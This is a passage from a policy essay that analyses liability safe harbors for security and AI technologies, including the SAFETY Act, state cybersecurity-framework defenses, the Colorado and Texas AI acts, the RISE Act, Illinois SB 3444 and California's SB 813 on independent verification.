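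Suppose a bomb detector misses a bomb, victims lose $500 million, and DHS had required the seller to carry $25 million of insurance. If DHS only designated the detector, the seller owes at most $25 million. If DHS also certified it, the seller probably owes nothing. Certification is therefore much closer to immunity than the word "presumption" suggests.

The insurance requirement provides some money for victims of a technology that DHS has only designated, and it gives an insurer a reason to check the product. But DHS cannot require more insurance than is available without unreasonably distorting the technology's price, so the largest losses stay with the victims or the public. The same would happen with an AI catastrophe, for which insurers might cover only a small fraction of the possible damage.

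A designation lasts five to eight years, after which the seller must apply for renewal. This lets DHS stop protecting new sales of an outdated product, although units sold during the term keep their protection. DHS also offers a temporary designation for technologies still in testing, so a new technique can get some protection before it has a long record. Both features guard against lock-in better than a fixed list would.

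### Has the SAFETY Act increased adoption?

DHS made the program's first awards in June 2004, about 19 months after the law passed, and had approved hundreds of technologies by the mid-2010s. These approvals show that companies wanted the protection, but not that it led them to deploy more or better security. Some recipients would probably have acted anyway. For example, DHS certified the National Football League's stadium security guidelines in 2008, but the league already had strong reasons to protect its fans.

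The law's main legal test came after a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017. The hotel company MGM asked federal courts to rule that it was not liable, partly because DHS had certified the security contractor's services. The Secretary of Homeland Security had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism, and victims' lawyers disputed that the law applied. The parties settled for about $800 million before any court ruled, so a company considering the program still cannot be sure how much protection it would provide.

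DHS has also applied the act to software, certifying products from the cybersecurity company FireEye in 2015. A House bill introduced by Representative Michael McCaul in 2013 would have extended the protections to certain cyberattacks that were not terrorism. Many security failures have no clear link to terrorism, so the existing law covers only a small part of a software company's risk. An AI version of the act would also need to cover more than terrorism, since the harm could come from an accident or an ordinary criminal.

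A similar program for AI would need a different approach to updates. DHS can review a bomb detector that stays much the same for five years, while an AI developer may replace its model several times a year. If every new model needed its own review, the agency could fall behind, and companies might delay safety improvements to keep their protection. If the protection carried over automatically, it might cover a system that nobody had examined.

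## Laws that reward following a named risk framework

Under Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, a company qualifies for protection by following a published cybersecurity risk framework, which is a set of guidelines for finding and managing risks. The SAFETY Act requires the Department of Homeland Security to review each technology before granting protection, but in Ohio nobody checks whether a company followed the framework unless it suffers a breach and someone sues. Other states copied the idea, and Colorado and Texas later adapted it to AI.

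### Ohio's defense

The Ohio law, now the Ohio Revised Code chapter *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, gives companies an affirmative defense against tort claims that blame a data breach on poor security. The company must prove that it had a written cybersecurity program, that it complied with the program, and that the program "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework. The appropriate program depends on the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools.

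Three of the six general frameworks on the list come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The other three come from the federal program that approves cloud services, the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, and two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. A company already subject to federal security rules, such as HIPAA's, can qualify by conforming to those rules.

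When a framework changes, companies have one year to conform to the new version. NIST published version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2024, so an Ohio company that relied on the old version had until February 2025 to switch. No Ohio official had to approve the new version, whereas EPA took more than a year to accept a new edition of its site inspection standard. If a company combines frameworks and two of them change, it has a year from the later revision to conform to both. If one changed in January and the other in December, the company could keep using the old version of the first for almost two years.

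### Weaker and stronger versions

Later laws kept Ohio's basic condition but changed what a company gets for meeting it.

| Law | Relief | Time to follow a revised framework |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio (2018) | Defense to tort claims over inadequate security | One year |
| Utah (2021) | Defense to claims over inadequate security, a poor response to a breach, or failure to notify people properly | One year |
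| Connecticut (2021) | No punitive damages | Six months |
| Texas (2025) | No punitive damages, for businesses with fewer than 250 employees | One year, or the revision's own start date if later |
| Federal health law (2021) | The regulator must consider security practices when it sets penalties | None stated |

Utah's *Cybersecurity Affirmative Defense Act* (2021) is the most generous of these laws because a company does not have to follow a listed framework. It can design its own "reasonable security program" if it trains its staff, assesses its risks and adjusts to new circumstances. The law firm Wiley points out in *Utah Establishes a Legal Safe Harbor for Companies* (2021) that Utah's list omits the NIST Cybersecurity Framework.

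A Utah company loses the defense if it had actual notice of a threat, did not take known remedies within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. A risk assessment does not count as notice. This lets companies assess their risks without worrying that they will lose the defense by doing so, but it also seems to protect a company that ignores a warning in its own assessment. Congress handled a similar problem better in the Superfund law, which requires buyers to act on the pollution they find to keep their protection.

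Connecticut's *An Act Incentivizing the Adoption of Cybersecurity Standards for Businesses* (2021) bars only punitive damages, which courts add to punish a defendant. It doesn't protect companies whose security failure resulted from gross negligence or willful misconduct. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for roughly that kind of conduct, so the law gives companies very little protection.

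The *Cybersecurity Program* chapter (2025) of the Texas Business and Commerce Code also bars only punitive damages, but it requires less of smaller businesses. Those with fewer than 20 employees need only simplified measures, including password policies and staff training. Those with 20 to 99 employees need the basic tier of the Center for Internet Security's controls, which includes specific techniques such as requiring a second form of identification for administrator accounts. Only businesses with 100 to 249 employees need to follow a full framework.

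The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon argues in *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* that the Texas law's narrow scope and ambiguities "do little to change the risk calculus". In the earlier model, a harbor that removed too little liability had no effect. The Texas law may be such a harbor, because punitive damages are probably a minor part of what a small business expects to pay after a breach.

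The federal version is weaker still. *Public Law 116-321* (2021) requires HHS to consider whether an organization covered by HIPAA had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months. If it did, HHS may reduce a fine, end an audit early or accept milder settlement terms, but it does not have to. HHS cannot increase a fine because an organization lacked these practices. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, HHS asked for public comments in 2022 on what should count as a recognized practice. For at least a year, then, organizations could not be sure what would earn them credit.

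### Whether these laws changed behavior

There is little public evidence that any of these laws led companies to improve their security, or that a company has used one to defeat a lawsuit. HHS was applying the federal version by August 2021, when its civil rights office was asking about recognized security practices in investigations and audits, according to Holland & Knight's *Get Ready for HIPAA Questions on Your Recognized Security Practices* (2021). This does not show that any organization paid a smaller fine or adopted new practices in response.

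Outsiders would have trouble spotting a successful use of the Ohio defense. A company usually has to prove an affirmative defense late in a lawsuit, after both sides have gathered evidence, and most data breach suits are dismissed or settled before then. The defense might help a company negotiate a smaller settlement, but outsiders would rarely find out. A company could also find it difficult to prove that it followed a framework. The law firm Vorys noted in *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* that many of the listed frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process.

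Changes in behavior are just as hard to measure. DHS keeps a record of SAFETY Act awards, but Ohio companies don't register their cybersecurity programs with anyone. Miller and Tucker could study encryption because hospitals reported in an annual survey whether they used it, but conformity to a framework is a matter of degree. Many companies also follow these frameworks because customers, insurers or government contracts require it. A good study would have to survey similar companies in Ohio and neighboring states before and after 2018.

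The effect may also be small. Ohio's defense covers only tort claims, so customers can still sue for breach of contract. It does not protect an Ohio company sued in another state under that state's law.

### Colorado's short-lived AI version

Colorado applied this approach to AI in *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). The act covered "high-risk" systems that make, or help to make, important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. Companies that developed or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

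The act had two safe harbors. The first, according to the legislature's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A developer got the presumption by giving its customers and the public specified information about the system and reporting known risks of discrimination. To get it, an employer or lender using the system had to run a risk management program, assess the system's impact, review the system every year, and let people appeal decisions, among other steps.

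The second was an affirmative defense for a company that "discovers and cures" a violation. The company had to discover the violation through red-teaming, an internal review or feedback it had encouraged. It also had to comply with the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It could instead follow another recognized framework that was at least about as strict as the act, and the attorney general could designate more.

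Both safe harbors applied only when the attorney general sued under the act, so they would not have affected a discrimination suit brought under another law. Ohio's law reduced a liability that companies already faced, whereas Colorado's created a new liability and a way to avoid it.

Companies never had to comply with the Colorado AI Act. Their duties were to begin in February 2026, but the state postponed them to June 30, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The AI company xAI challenged the act in federal court. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, 2026, and three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request, LawFuel reported. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and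 Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has neither safe harbor. It requires companies to tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. Companies no longer need risk management programs or impact assessments, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes. Complying with the new law is not a defense under any other law.

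A company still gets 60 days to cure a violation before the state can sue, if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible. The attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the provision expires in 2030. From 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many companies got this chance and how many failed to use it. Ohio has no such record for its defense, and a legislature that wanted to know whether an AI safe harbor worked could copy this requirement.

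### What the AI frameworks ask a company to do

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. It divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage.

1. **Govern.** The employer puts a named manager in charge and writes down who can approve the system or shut it off.
2. **Map.** It records what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. In this case the system learned from ten years of the employer's own hiring decisions, which may have been biased.
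3. **Measure.** It chooses a test for bias and finds that the system recommends 30% of the men and 21% of the women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, below the 80% that federal agencies have long used as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination.
4. **Manage.** It decides what to do about the gap, records the decision and keeps monitoring the system.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is similar but more formal. The employer would adopt an AI policy, assess the system's effects on people, and explain which of the standard's 38 suggested controls it uses and why. It would also run internal audits, and senior managers would review the results. A company can hire an outside body to certify that it complies with the ISO standard, but not with NIST's framework.

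Neither document tells the employer how to close the gap between men and women, sets a maximum gap or requires a particular test for bias. The employer could retrain the model, have a person review the rankings, abandon the system, or remove an input that puts women at a disadvantage, such as gaps in employment. Colorado's act likewise required a company's impact assessment to describe "any metrics used" to evaluate its system, but did not name any.

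The cybersecurity frameworks are more specific than the AI frameworks, so they give a court much more to check. One of the NIST publications on Ohio's list is a catalog of more than a thousand security controls, including encryption and limits on failed logins. Ohio's law is still a process rule, but a court can check a company's program against techniques that security experts broadly agree on.

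### Lock-in or paperwork

The main argument for a framework condition is that it avoids lock-in. If someone invents a better way to remove bias from a hiring model, the employer can adopt it immediately and keep its legal protection. When experts learn more about the risks, NIST or ISO can revise the framework without a new statute. This is an advantage over HIPAA's list of identifiers, which is rarely updated.

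Critics usually reply that such laws reward paperwork. An employer could choose a lenient test, record a reason for accepting the result and still have followed the procedure. To see how much this could matter in the earlier model, suppose that following a framework costs 0.5 and, in the worst case, does nothing to reduce the risk. Suppose also that the safe harbor again removes 80% of the company's liability of 50.

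| Company's choice | Total cost to the company | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Better technique, no framework | 2.00 | 2 |
| Framework and better technique | 1.70 | 2 |
| Framework only | 1.50 | 10 |

Without the safe harbor, the company would buy the better technique. With it, the company saves money by doing only the paperwork, and expected harm rises from 2 to 10. This happens at any liability between 12.5 and 62.5. Under a technique rule, the company would use the listed technique, and expected harm would be 4. A framework condition avoids favoring an inferior technique, but it can weaken the incentive to use any technique.

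The worst case is too pessimistic for many companies. An employer that has never compared its results for men and women may well fix a disparity once it has to look for one. Colorado also required a company to cure the violation before using the defense, and paperwork alone would not cure it. The danger is greatest for companies that already understand their risks, as most frontier developers probably do, because they learn little from the procedure and still get the protection.

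Tying a law to someone else's framework also causes problems when the framework changes. Colorado's defense required compliance with the latest version but, unlike Ohio's, gave companies no time to switch. It also made a state protection depend on a federal agency. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI framework. Colorado required alternative frameworks to be about as strict as its act but set no such test for NIST's, so a weaker NIST version would have counted automatically.

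### Texas and red-teaming

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) took effect on January 1, 2026. Legislators introduced it in December 2024 as a broad bill on high-risk AI and later narrowed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*. The final version, the *Artificial Intelligence Protection* chapter (2025) of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, mostly bans intentional misconduct. For example, a company may not build or use an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully.

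Only the attorney general can sue under the act, apart from some follow-up sanctions by licensing agencies. A company cannot be liable if it "discovers a violation" in one of four ways:

- feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred;
- testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing";
- following guidelines from state agencies;
- an internal review, if the company also "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework.

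The profile is a 2024 supplement to NIST's framework for systems that generate text, images and other content. To use this defense under the statute, a company that follows the framework must also discover the violation through an internal review. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the defense more broadly, listing substantial compliance with NIST's framework as sufficient by itself.

Framework laws do favor one technique, red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. To test a hiring model, a red team might submit pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. To test a chatbot, its members might pose as suicidal users and try to get it to encourage suicide. In Colorado, a company that found a violation through red-teaming still had to comply with a framework. In Texas, only a company that relies on internal review has to do so. Red-teaming is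 therefore the simpler route in Texas, and NIST's profile also recommends it.

Rewarding a company for what its tests find, rather than for having run them, gives it some reason to test thoroughly, because a superficial test that misses a violation gives no protection against that violation. Protecting companies that look for problems is also sensible. The attorney general can demand a company's performance metrics and a list of its system's known limitations, so without a defense, a careful company would be creating evidence against itself.

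But the Texas incentive is weak. A company can get the same protection by waiting for a user to complain, which takes no effort. Colorado at least required companies to encourage such feedback. The Texas defense also does not explicitly require the company to fix what it finds. Read literally, it would protect a company that found a violation through red-teaming and left it in place, although a court might well refuse to read it that way.

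The defense also adds little to the act's other protections. A company already has 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies it, and it owes no penalty for a system it has not deployed. The defense matters mainly for violations that a company cannot cure or does not cure in time. Each incurable violation carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000, which is small for a large AI company unless a court counts many violations.

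Red-teaming is also poorly suited to a law about intent, because it can show that a chatbot encourages suicide but not that the company meant it to. A company that did intend this would already know about it. The defense would be more useful in a law that made companies liable for careless design, where liability depends on what they should have known.

TRAIGA has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to tell whether it has led companies to do more red-teaming. Many AI developers were already doing it for their own reasons. The defense applies only to the attorney general's lawsuits, which is the biggest gap in the incentive. If a red team found that a chatbot encouraged suicide and the company failed to fix it, the company might have a defense against the state, but a user's family could still sue in tort, and the test results could be their best evidence.

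## Immunity in exchange for published safety documents

Two AI bills from 2025 and 2026 would protect a developer mainly for publishing safety documents, whereas Ohio rewards a company for how it manages its security and Texas for what its tests find. One is a federal bill covering mistakes by AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, and the other is an Illinois bill covering catastrophes. Neither has become law, so there is no record of how companies would respond, but the texts are specific enough to show what each bill would reward.

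### The RISE Act

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would make developers immune from civil suits over errors in AI products that licensed professionals use to serve clients. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Senate in June 2025. An "error" includes a false or incomplete output if a reasonable developer could foresee that it would cause harm. The immunity would therefore cover foreseeable mistakes, the usual subject of negligence suits.

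To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before it releases the product, and keep them current.

- A **model card** describes the product's training data sources, test methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards against errors. It must follow industry standards and be at least as rigorous as the cards of the developer's peers.
- A **model specification** contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior. These include the system prompt (text the model receives before a user's question), any "constitution" or similar document that guided its training, and the instructions given to people who rated its answers during training.

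The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the uses it suits.

The peer standard for model cards is a weakness of the bill because it would largely let AI companies set their own standard of disclosure. Judge Hand refused to let an industry set its own standard of care in *The T.J. Hooper*. If the leading developers all published less detailed cards, the legal minimum would probably fall too.

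A developer may redact parts of the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing.

The developer has 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new flaw. Suppose it learns on March 1 that its tool misreads some drug doses. A patient harmed on March 20 normally could not sue the developer. A patient harmed on April 5 could sue only if the developer still hadn't updated the documents and the missing update caused the harm, for example because the doctor would have double-checked the dose after reading it. The bill doesn't require the developer to fix the flaw.

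The immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and people could still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. It also applies only to professional use, so someone who asked a chatbot for medical advice directly could still sue.

The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis argues that disclosure would let professionals judge what a tool can do before they rely on it (*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). Professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give.

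Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised Lummis's office on the draft, tentatively endorsed the bill, according to VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). He worried that 30 days could be too long in a crisis and that companies might redact too much. As with any safe harbor, a company could also decline the offer, accepting liability to keep its specification secret.

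The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*. Unless Congress passes it first, it will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Illinois SB 3444

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, deals with much larger harms. It would shield developers of frontier models, defined as models that took more than 10²⁶ computational operations or over $100 million of computing to train. The shield covers "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways:

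- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

The developer keeps the shield if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and met two other conditions. It must have published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model. It must also have published a transparency report at release that summarized its test results and what it did about any risks.

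In the protocol, the developer has to summarize how it tests for critical harms, which safeguards it uses, how it protects the model from theft and whether it uses outside evaluators. The developer chooses its own danger thresholds and needs to give only an "illustrative summary" of what it might do if a model reaches one. It can redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets or "proprietary information" without having to explain why, whereas the RISE Act requires an explanation.

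A developer can skip the documents for a new model if it doesn't reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it has already evaluated.

A developer with a broadly similar protocol can also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice for general-purpose models. Alternatively, it can sign an agreement that lets a US federal agency study its models, helps the agency evaluate dangers such as cyberattacks, and allows the government to publish information about evaluations of released models. OpenAI had promoted the general idea in California the year before, in a letter from its global affairs chief to the governor (Lehane, 2025, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

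The federal agreement would give outsiders a better view of the risks than a self-written report, but a model that did badly in the government's tests would still qualify under the bill.

A developer can also qualify by complying with another state's similar law. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, already requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so many developers would probably have received the Illinois shield for doing what they already had to do.

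The shield also has an odd threshold. If a developer's carelessness killed 99 people and injured nobody else, the victims' families could sue as usual, but one more death would bring the case under the shield. The proposal for private AI governance described earlier discusses the opposite option, ending a developer's protection once damage passes a threshold such as $500 million.

The largest developers could pay far more than the Illinois threshold of $1 billion, so the shield would remove liability that might still influence them. This holds even if, as a defender of the threshold could argue, no company could pay for the very worst catastrophes.

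### What a weak safeguard would cost the developer

Both bills make protection depend on documents rather than on how well a safeguard works. Like the framework laws, they avoid most of the lock-in problem but give a developer little legal reason to use any technique. The table covers only cases where the developer was at most careless, since neither bill protects reckless conduct.

| What the developer does | RISE Act | Illinois SB 3444 |
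|---|---|---|
| Describes a weak safeguard honestly | Keeps its protection | Keeps its protection |
| Switches to a better safeguard | Gains no extra protection | Gains no extra protection |
| Knowingly exaggerates how well the safeguard works | People can sue for fraud or misrepresentation | No specific penalty, except for false statements about a federal agreement |
| Finds a serious flaw after release and tells nobody | After 30 days, loses protection for harm caused by the missing update | Keeps its protection |

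The exclusion for recklessness limits this immunity somewhat. Recklessness generally means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Suppose a developer reports that testers got past its bioweapons filter in a third of attempts, and releases the model anyway. If terrorists later used the model to build a weapon, the victims' lawyers would quote that report as evidence that the developer knew the risk. A developer that ran easier tests or summarized them vaguely would be harder to prove reckless. SB 3444 could therefore discourage the candid reporting it is meant to produce.

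This arrangement could also discourage ambitious safety protocols. A developer may lose its immunity if it skips even one promised test before release, so it has a reason to promise fewer and less demanding tests.

### Can disclosure replace liability?

Supporters of this approach can answer that developers face pressure from buyers and insurers as well as courts. Buyers may avoid a product with a poor model card, and insurers may charge more to cover the professionals who use it.

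This argument partly holds for the RISE Act. In the earlier model, the better technique costs 1 and cuts expected harm from 10 to 2. With full immunity, the developer saves nothing in liability by using it. But a doctor who expected to pay for the whole harm would pay up to 8 more for the safer tool, so the developer could still profit by using the technique.

However, the doctor may not expect to pay that much. A doctor who used the tool with reasonable care would not be negligent, and with the developer immune, the patient would bear the loss. If doctors expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm, they would pay 0.80 extra for the safer tool, which is less than its extra cost. They would also need to understand the model card well enough to compare products.

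The argument is much weaker for SB 3444, because most victims of a biological attack would never have bought anything from the developer. The developer's customers have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers, and the shield removes the developer's liability to those strangers.

Immunity also makes published documents harder to check. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal records, which may show that a safety report was misleading. The RISE Act would still allow fraud suits, but a patient would need some reason to suspect a deliberate falsehood before they could obtain those records. Insurers, too, have less reason to examine a developer's safeguards against harms it cannot be sued for.

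Disclosure is still useful because professionals need to know how their tools fail, and researchers can learn a lot from a detailed model specification. But a legislature can require disclosure without offering immunity in return, as Illinois soon did.

### How Illinois chose a different bill

OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444 in the spring of 2026, arguing that state rules should fit with a future federal system. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety plans and set up a system for reporting incidents.

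Two law professors also criticized the shield. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that the law does not usually require proof of intent or recklessness when a company does something highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills that would increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that 90% of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to the advocacy group Secure AI, which ran the poll. The poll question, as reported, did not mention the bill's conditions, so the result probably overstates opposition to the bill itself. But even the bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, said in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief.

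In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the safe harbor. According to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), the company said it had backed the bill for other reasons and that people had mistaken its silence on the provision for support. This explanation is not fully convincing, because in an April statement quoted by PPC Land, OpenAI had said it supported "approaches like this" without mentioning an exception for the safe harbor.

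SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, and the bill history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) listed no further action as of June. The bill can be revived until the legislature's two-year term ends in January 2027, but its immunity provision has little chance without the support of OpenAI or the bill's sponsor.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, a later version of SB 3261. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits. People harmed by AI cannot sue under the act but may still be able to bring ordinary negligence and product liability claims, according to Legal Examiner's *Illinois new AI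 law starts January 2027*. Illinois therefore got much of the disclosure in SB 3444 without blocking those lawsuits.

### Liability without a safe harbor

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, wants to increase developers' liability. In July 2026 it promoted a model bill for states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, which would make developers strictly liable for harms of about the size covered by SB 3444's proposed liability shield. The thresholds are 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer would have to pay even if it had been careful, and could not argue that the model had acted on its own.

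The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives two main reasons. Victims can rarely prove negligence because the developer holds the evidence about design and testing. A developer that expects to pay for a catastrophe also has a strong incentive to make its model safe before release.

Strict liability also leaves the choice of technique to the developer. In the earlier model, a company facing the full liability of 100 chooses the better technique, at a total cost of 3. If someone then invents another technique that also costs 1 but cuts the chance of harm to 1%, the company will switch to it because its total cost would fall to 2. No legislature or agency has to hear of the invention first.

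The strongest objection is that the worst catastrophes could cost more than any developer owns (the judgment-proof problem), and the model bill does not require insurance. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI has suggested compulsory insurance, which would also give insurers a reason to estimate the size of the risks. Nuclear power has such a system, and its insurance pools paid about $71 million after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, according to PPC Land.

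Victims would also still have to prove that the model caused the harm. That could be difficult if terrorists had used several AI models along with textbooks and expert help.

Technology companies object that strict liability is unfair when nobody can fully predict a product's behavior. NetChoice (2026), a trade association, made this argument against an Illinois chatbot bill and said existing fraud and negligence laws were enough. But a developer that cannot predict what its model will do can still test it for longer, limit who uses it or delay its release. Schwartzstein and Shleifer raise a more serious concern, that the threat of large damages could keep valuable products off the market. The model bill reduces this problem by covering only catastrophes, and it exempts universities, users and most businesses that build on someone else's model.

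The Future of Life Institute's other proposal, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, also covers smaller harms. It would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. An Illinois bill introduced in February 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, also deals with product liability suits against AI developers.

Unlike the strict liability bill, the institute's product liability bill names techniques. A court deciding whether a model was defective would have to consider, among other things, whether people could monitor and stop it, whether its refusals and output filters resisted attempts to get around them, and whether a sufficiently independent red team had tested it. Developers would have to keep records of this work for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

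The court would weigh these measures as factors, so using them does not guarantee protection. Complying with a regulation or industry standard would not by itself defeat a claim either. A developer would still have a reason to adopt something better than the listed measures, although the list could influence its choice. For example, a developer that found a reliable way to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model during training might keep paying for an output filter that no longer reduced the risk, because a court would ask whether it had one.

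## Legal credit for independent verification of AI systems

The Illinois immunity bill would have protected developers largely for publishing and following their own safety documents. California's SB 813 originally set a more demanding condition, offering nearly complete protection from lawsuits if an outside organization certified the AI system. Lawmakers removed that protection before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. The law creates a voluntary system for recognizing independent verification organizations (IVOs) and provides that an audit counts as evidence in court.

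### From a shield to a piece of evidence

SB 813 originally concerned how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, according to the bill digests on CalMatters. In March 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for certifying AI. The attorney general would designate private certifiers, and a certificate from one of them would be an affirmative defense to claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

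This protection covered everyone who used a certified system as well as its developer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gives the example of a company that puts certified driving software in its vehicles despite noticing serious safety problems. If a vehicle killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable. The analysis adds that companies using a certified system would have a reason not to look into its dangers, so that nobody could show they had caused harm intentionally.

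In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. A plaintiff could overcome this presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This left the developer with little protection, because people who sue for negligence already have to present evidence of carelessness, and the same evidence could defeat the presumption.

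California's SB 813 stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in May 2025 and returned in January 2026 without any legal protection, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) and the digests. Amendments in an Assembly committee in July added a sentence about lawsuits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Under the final wording of that sentence, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

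Most American courts already treat compliance with a safety standard this way. The sentence may spare a developer an argument over whether the court can consider the audit, but it doesn't set how much weight the audit should get. An audit could also help the other side, for example if the auditor had warned of a flaw that the developer never fixed.

The table compares the versions of SB 813 with the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026.

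| Bill | Must developers use a verifier? | Developer's protection in court | Verifier's protection in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | No | Affirmative defense | None |
| SB 813, May 2025 | No | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | None |
| SB 813, January 2026 | No | None | None |
| SB 813, as signed | No | An audit is relevant evidence | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yes, the largest ones | None in its verification rules | Immunity except for willful misconduct |

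### Objections to the 2025 bill

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that the shield was unnecessary if a certifier set good standards, because a developer could already point to its compliance in court. They argued that it was harmful if the standards were poor, because victims could lose their claims.

A coalition of technology and children's advocacy groups gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brought down a passenger plane. Under the bill, the developer would escape liability as long as it had not meant to shoot down the plane, even if the attorney general was already trying to remove the organization that certified the drone. The coalition also objected to giving private bodies so much public authority. The bill seemed to require the attorney general to designate at least one certifier, even if no applicant was good enough.

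Business groups also opposed the bill, but their published objections mostly concerned the certifiers, not the shield. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers, and that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, preferred established standards bodies such as ISO. Both wanted industry to have a larger role. In January 2026, after the shield was gone, TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to a Senate floor analysis filed with CalMatters.

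TechNet had a point, because removing the shield answered the main objection from victims' advocates but also removed most of the legal reason to get certified.

Fathom, the AI safety nonprofit that sponsored the bill, had an interest in the outcome. It told the Senate committee that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify as certifiers. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman said in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that Fathom would bring back a refined version in 2026 with a different type of legal protection, and expected similar bills in other states.

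Legislators in Virginia, Connecticut (HB 5222) and Ohio (HB 628) have since proposed verification bills. In its July 2026 letter opposing SB 813, TechNet cited the Ohio proposal and a pilot program in another Connecticut bill, SB 5, as signs of a growing patchwork. It warned that the states' definitions of best practice might be technically incompatible. This is a serious worry if verification is compulsory or earns a large legal reward, but a developer can ignore a voluntary program that offers only a small reward.

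### How California will choose verifiers

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but it gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the rules for designating IVOs. That deadline is for the rules, so the first designation could come later.

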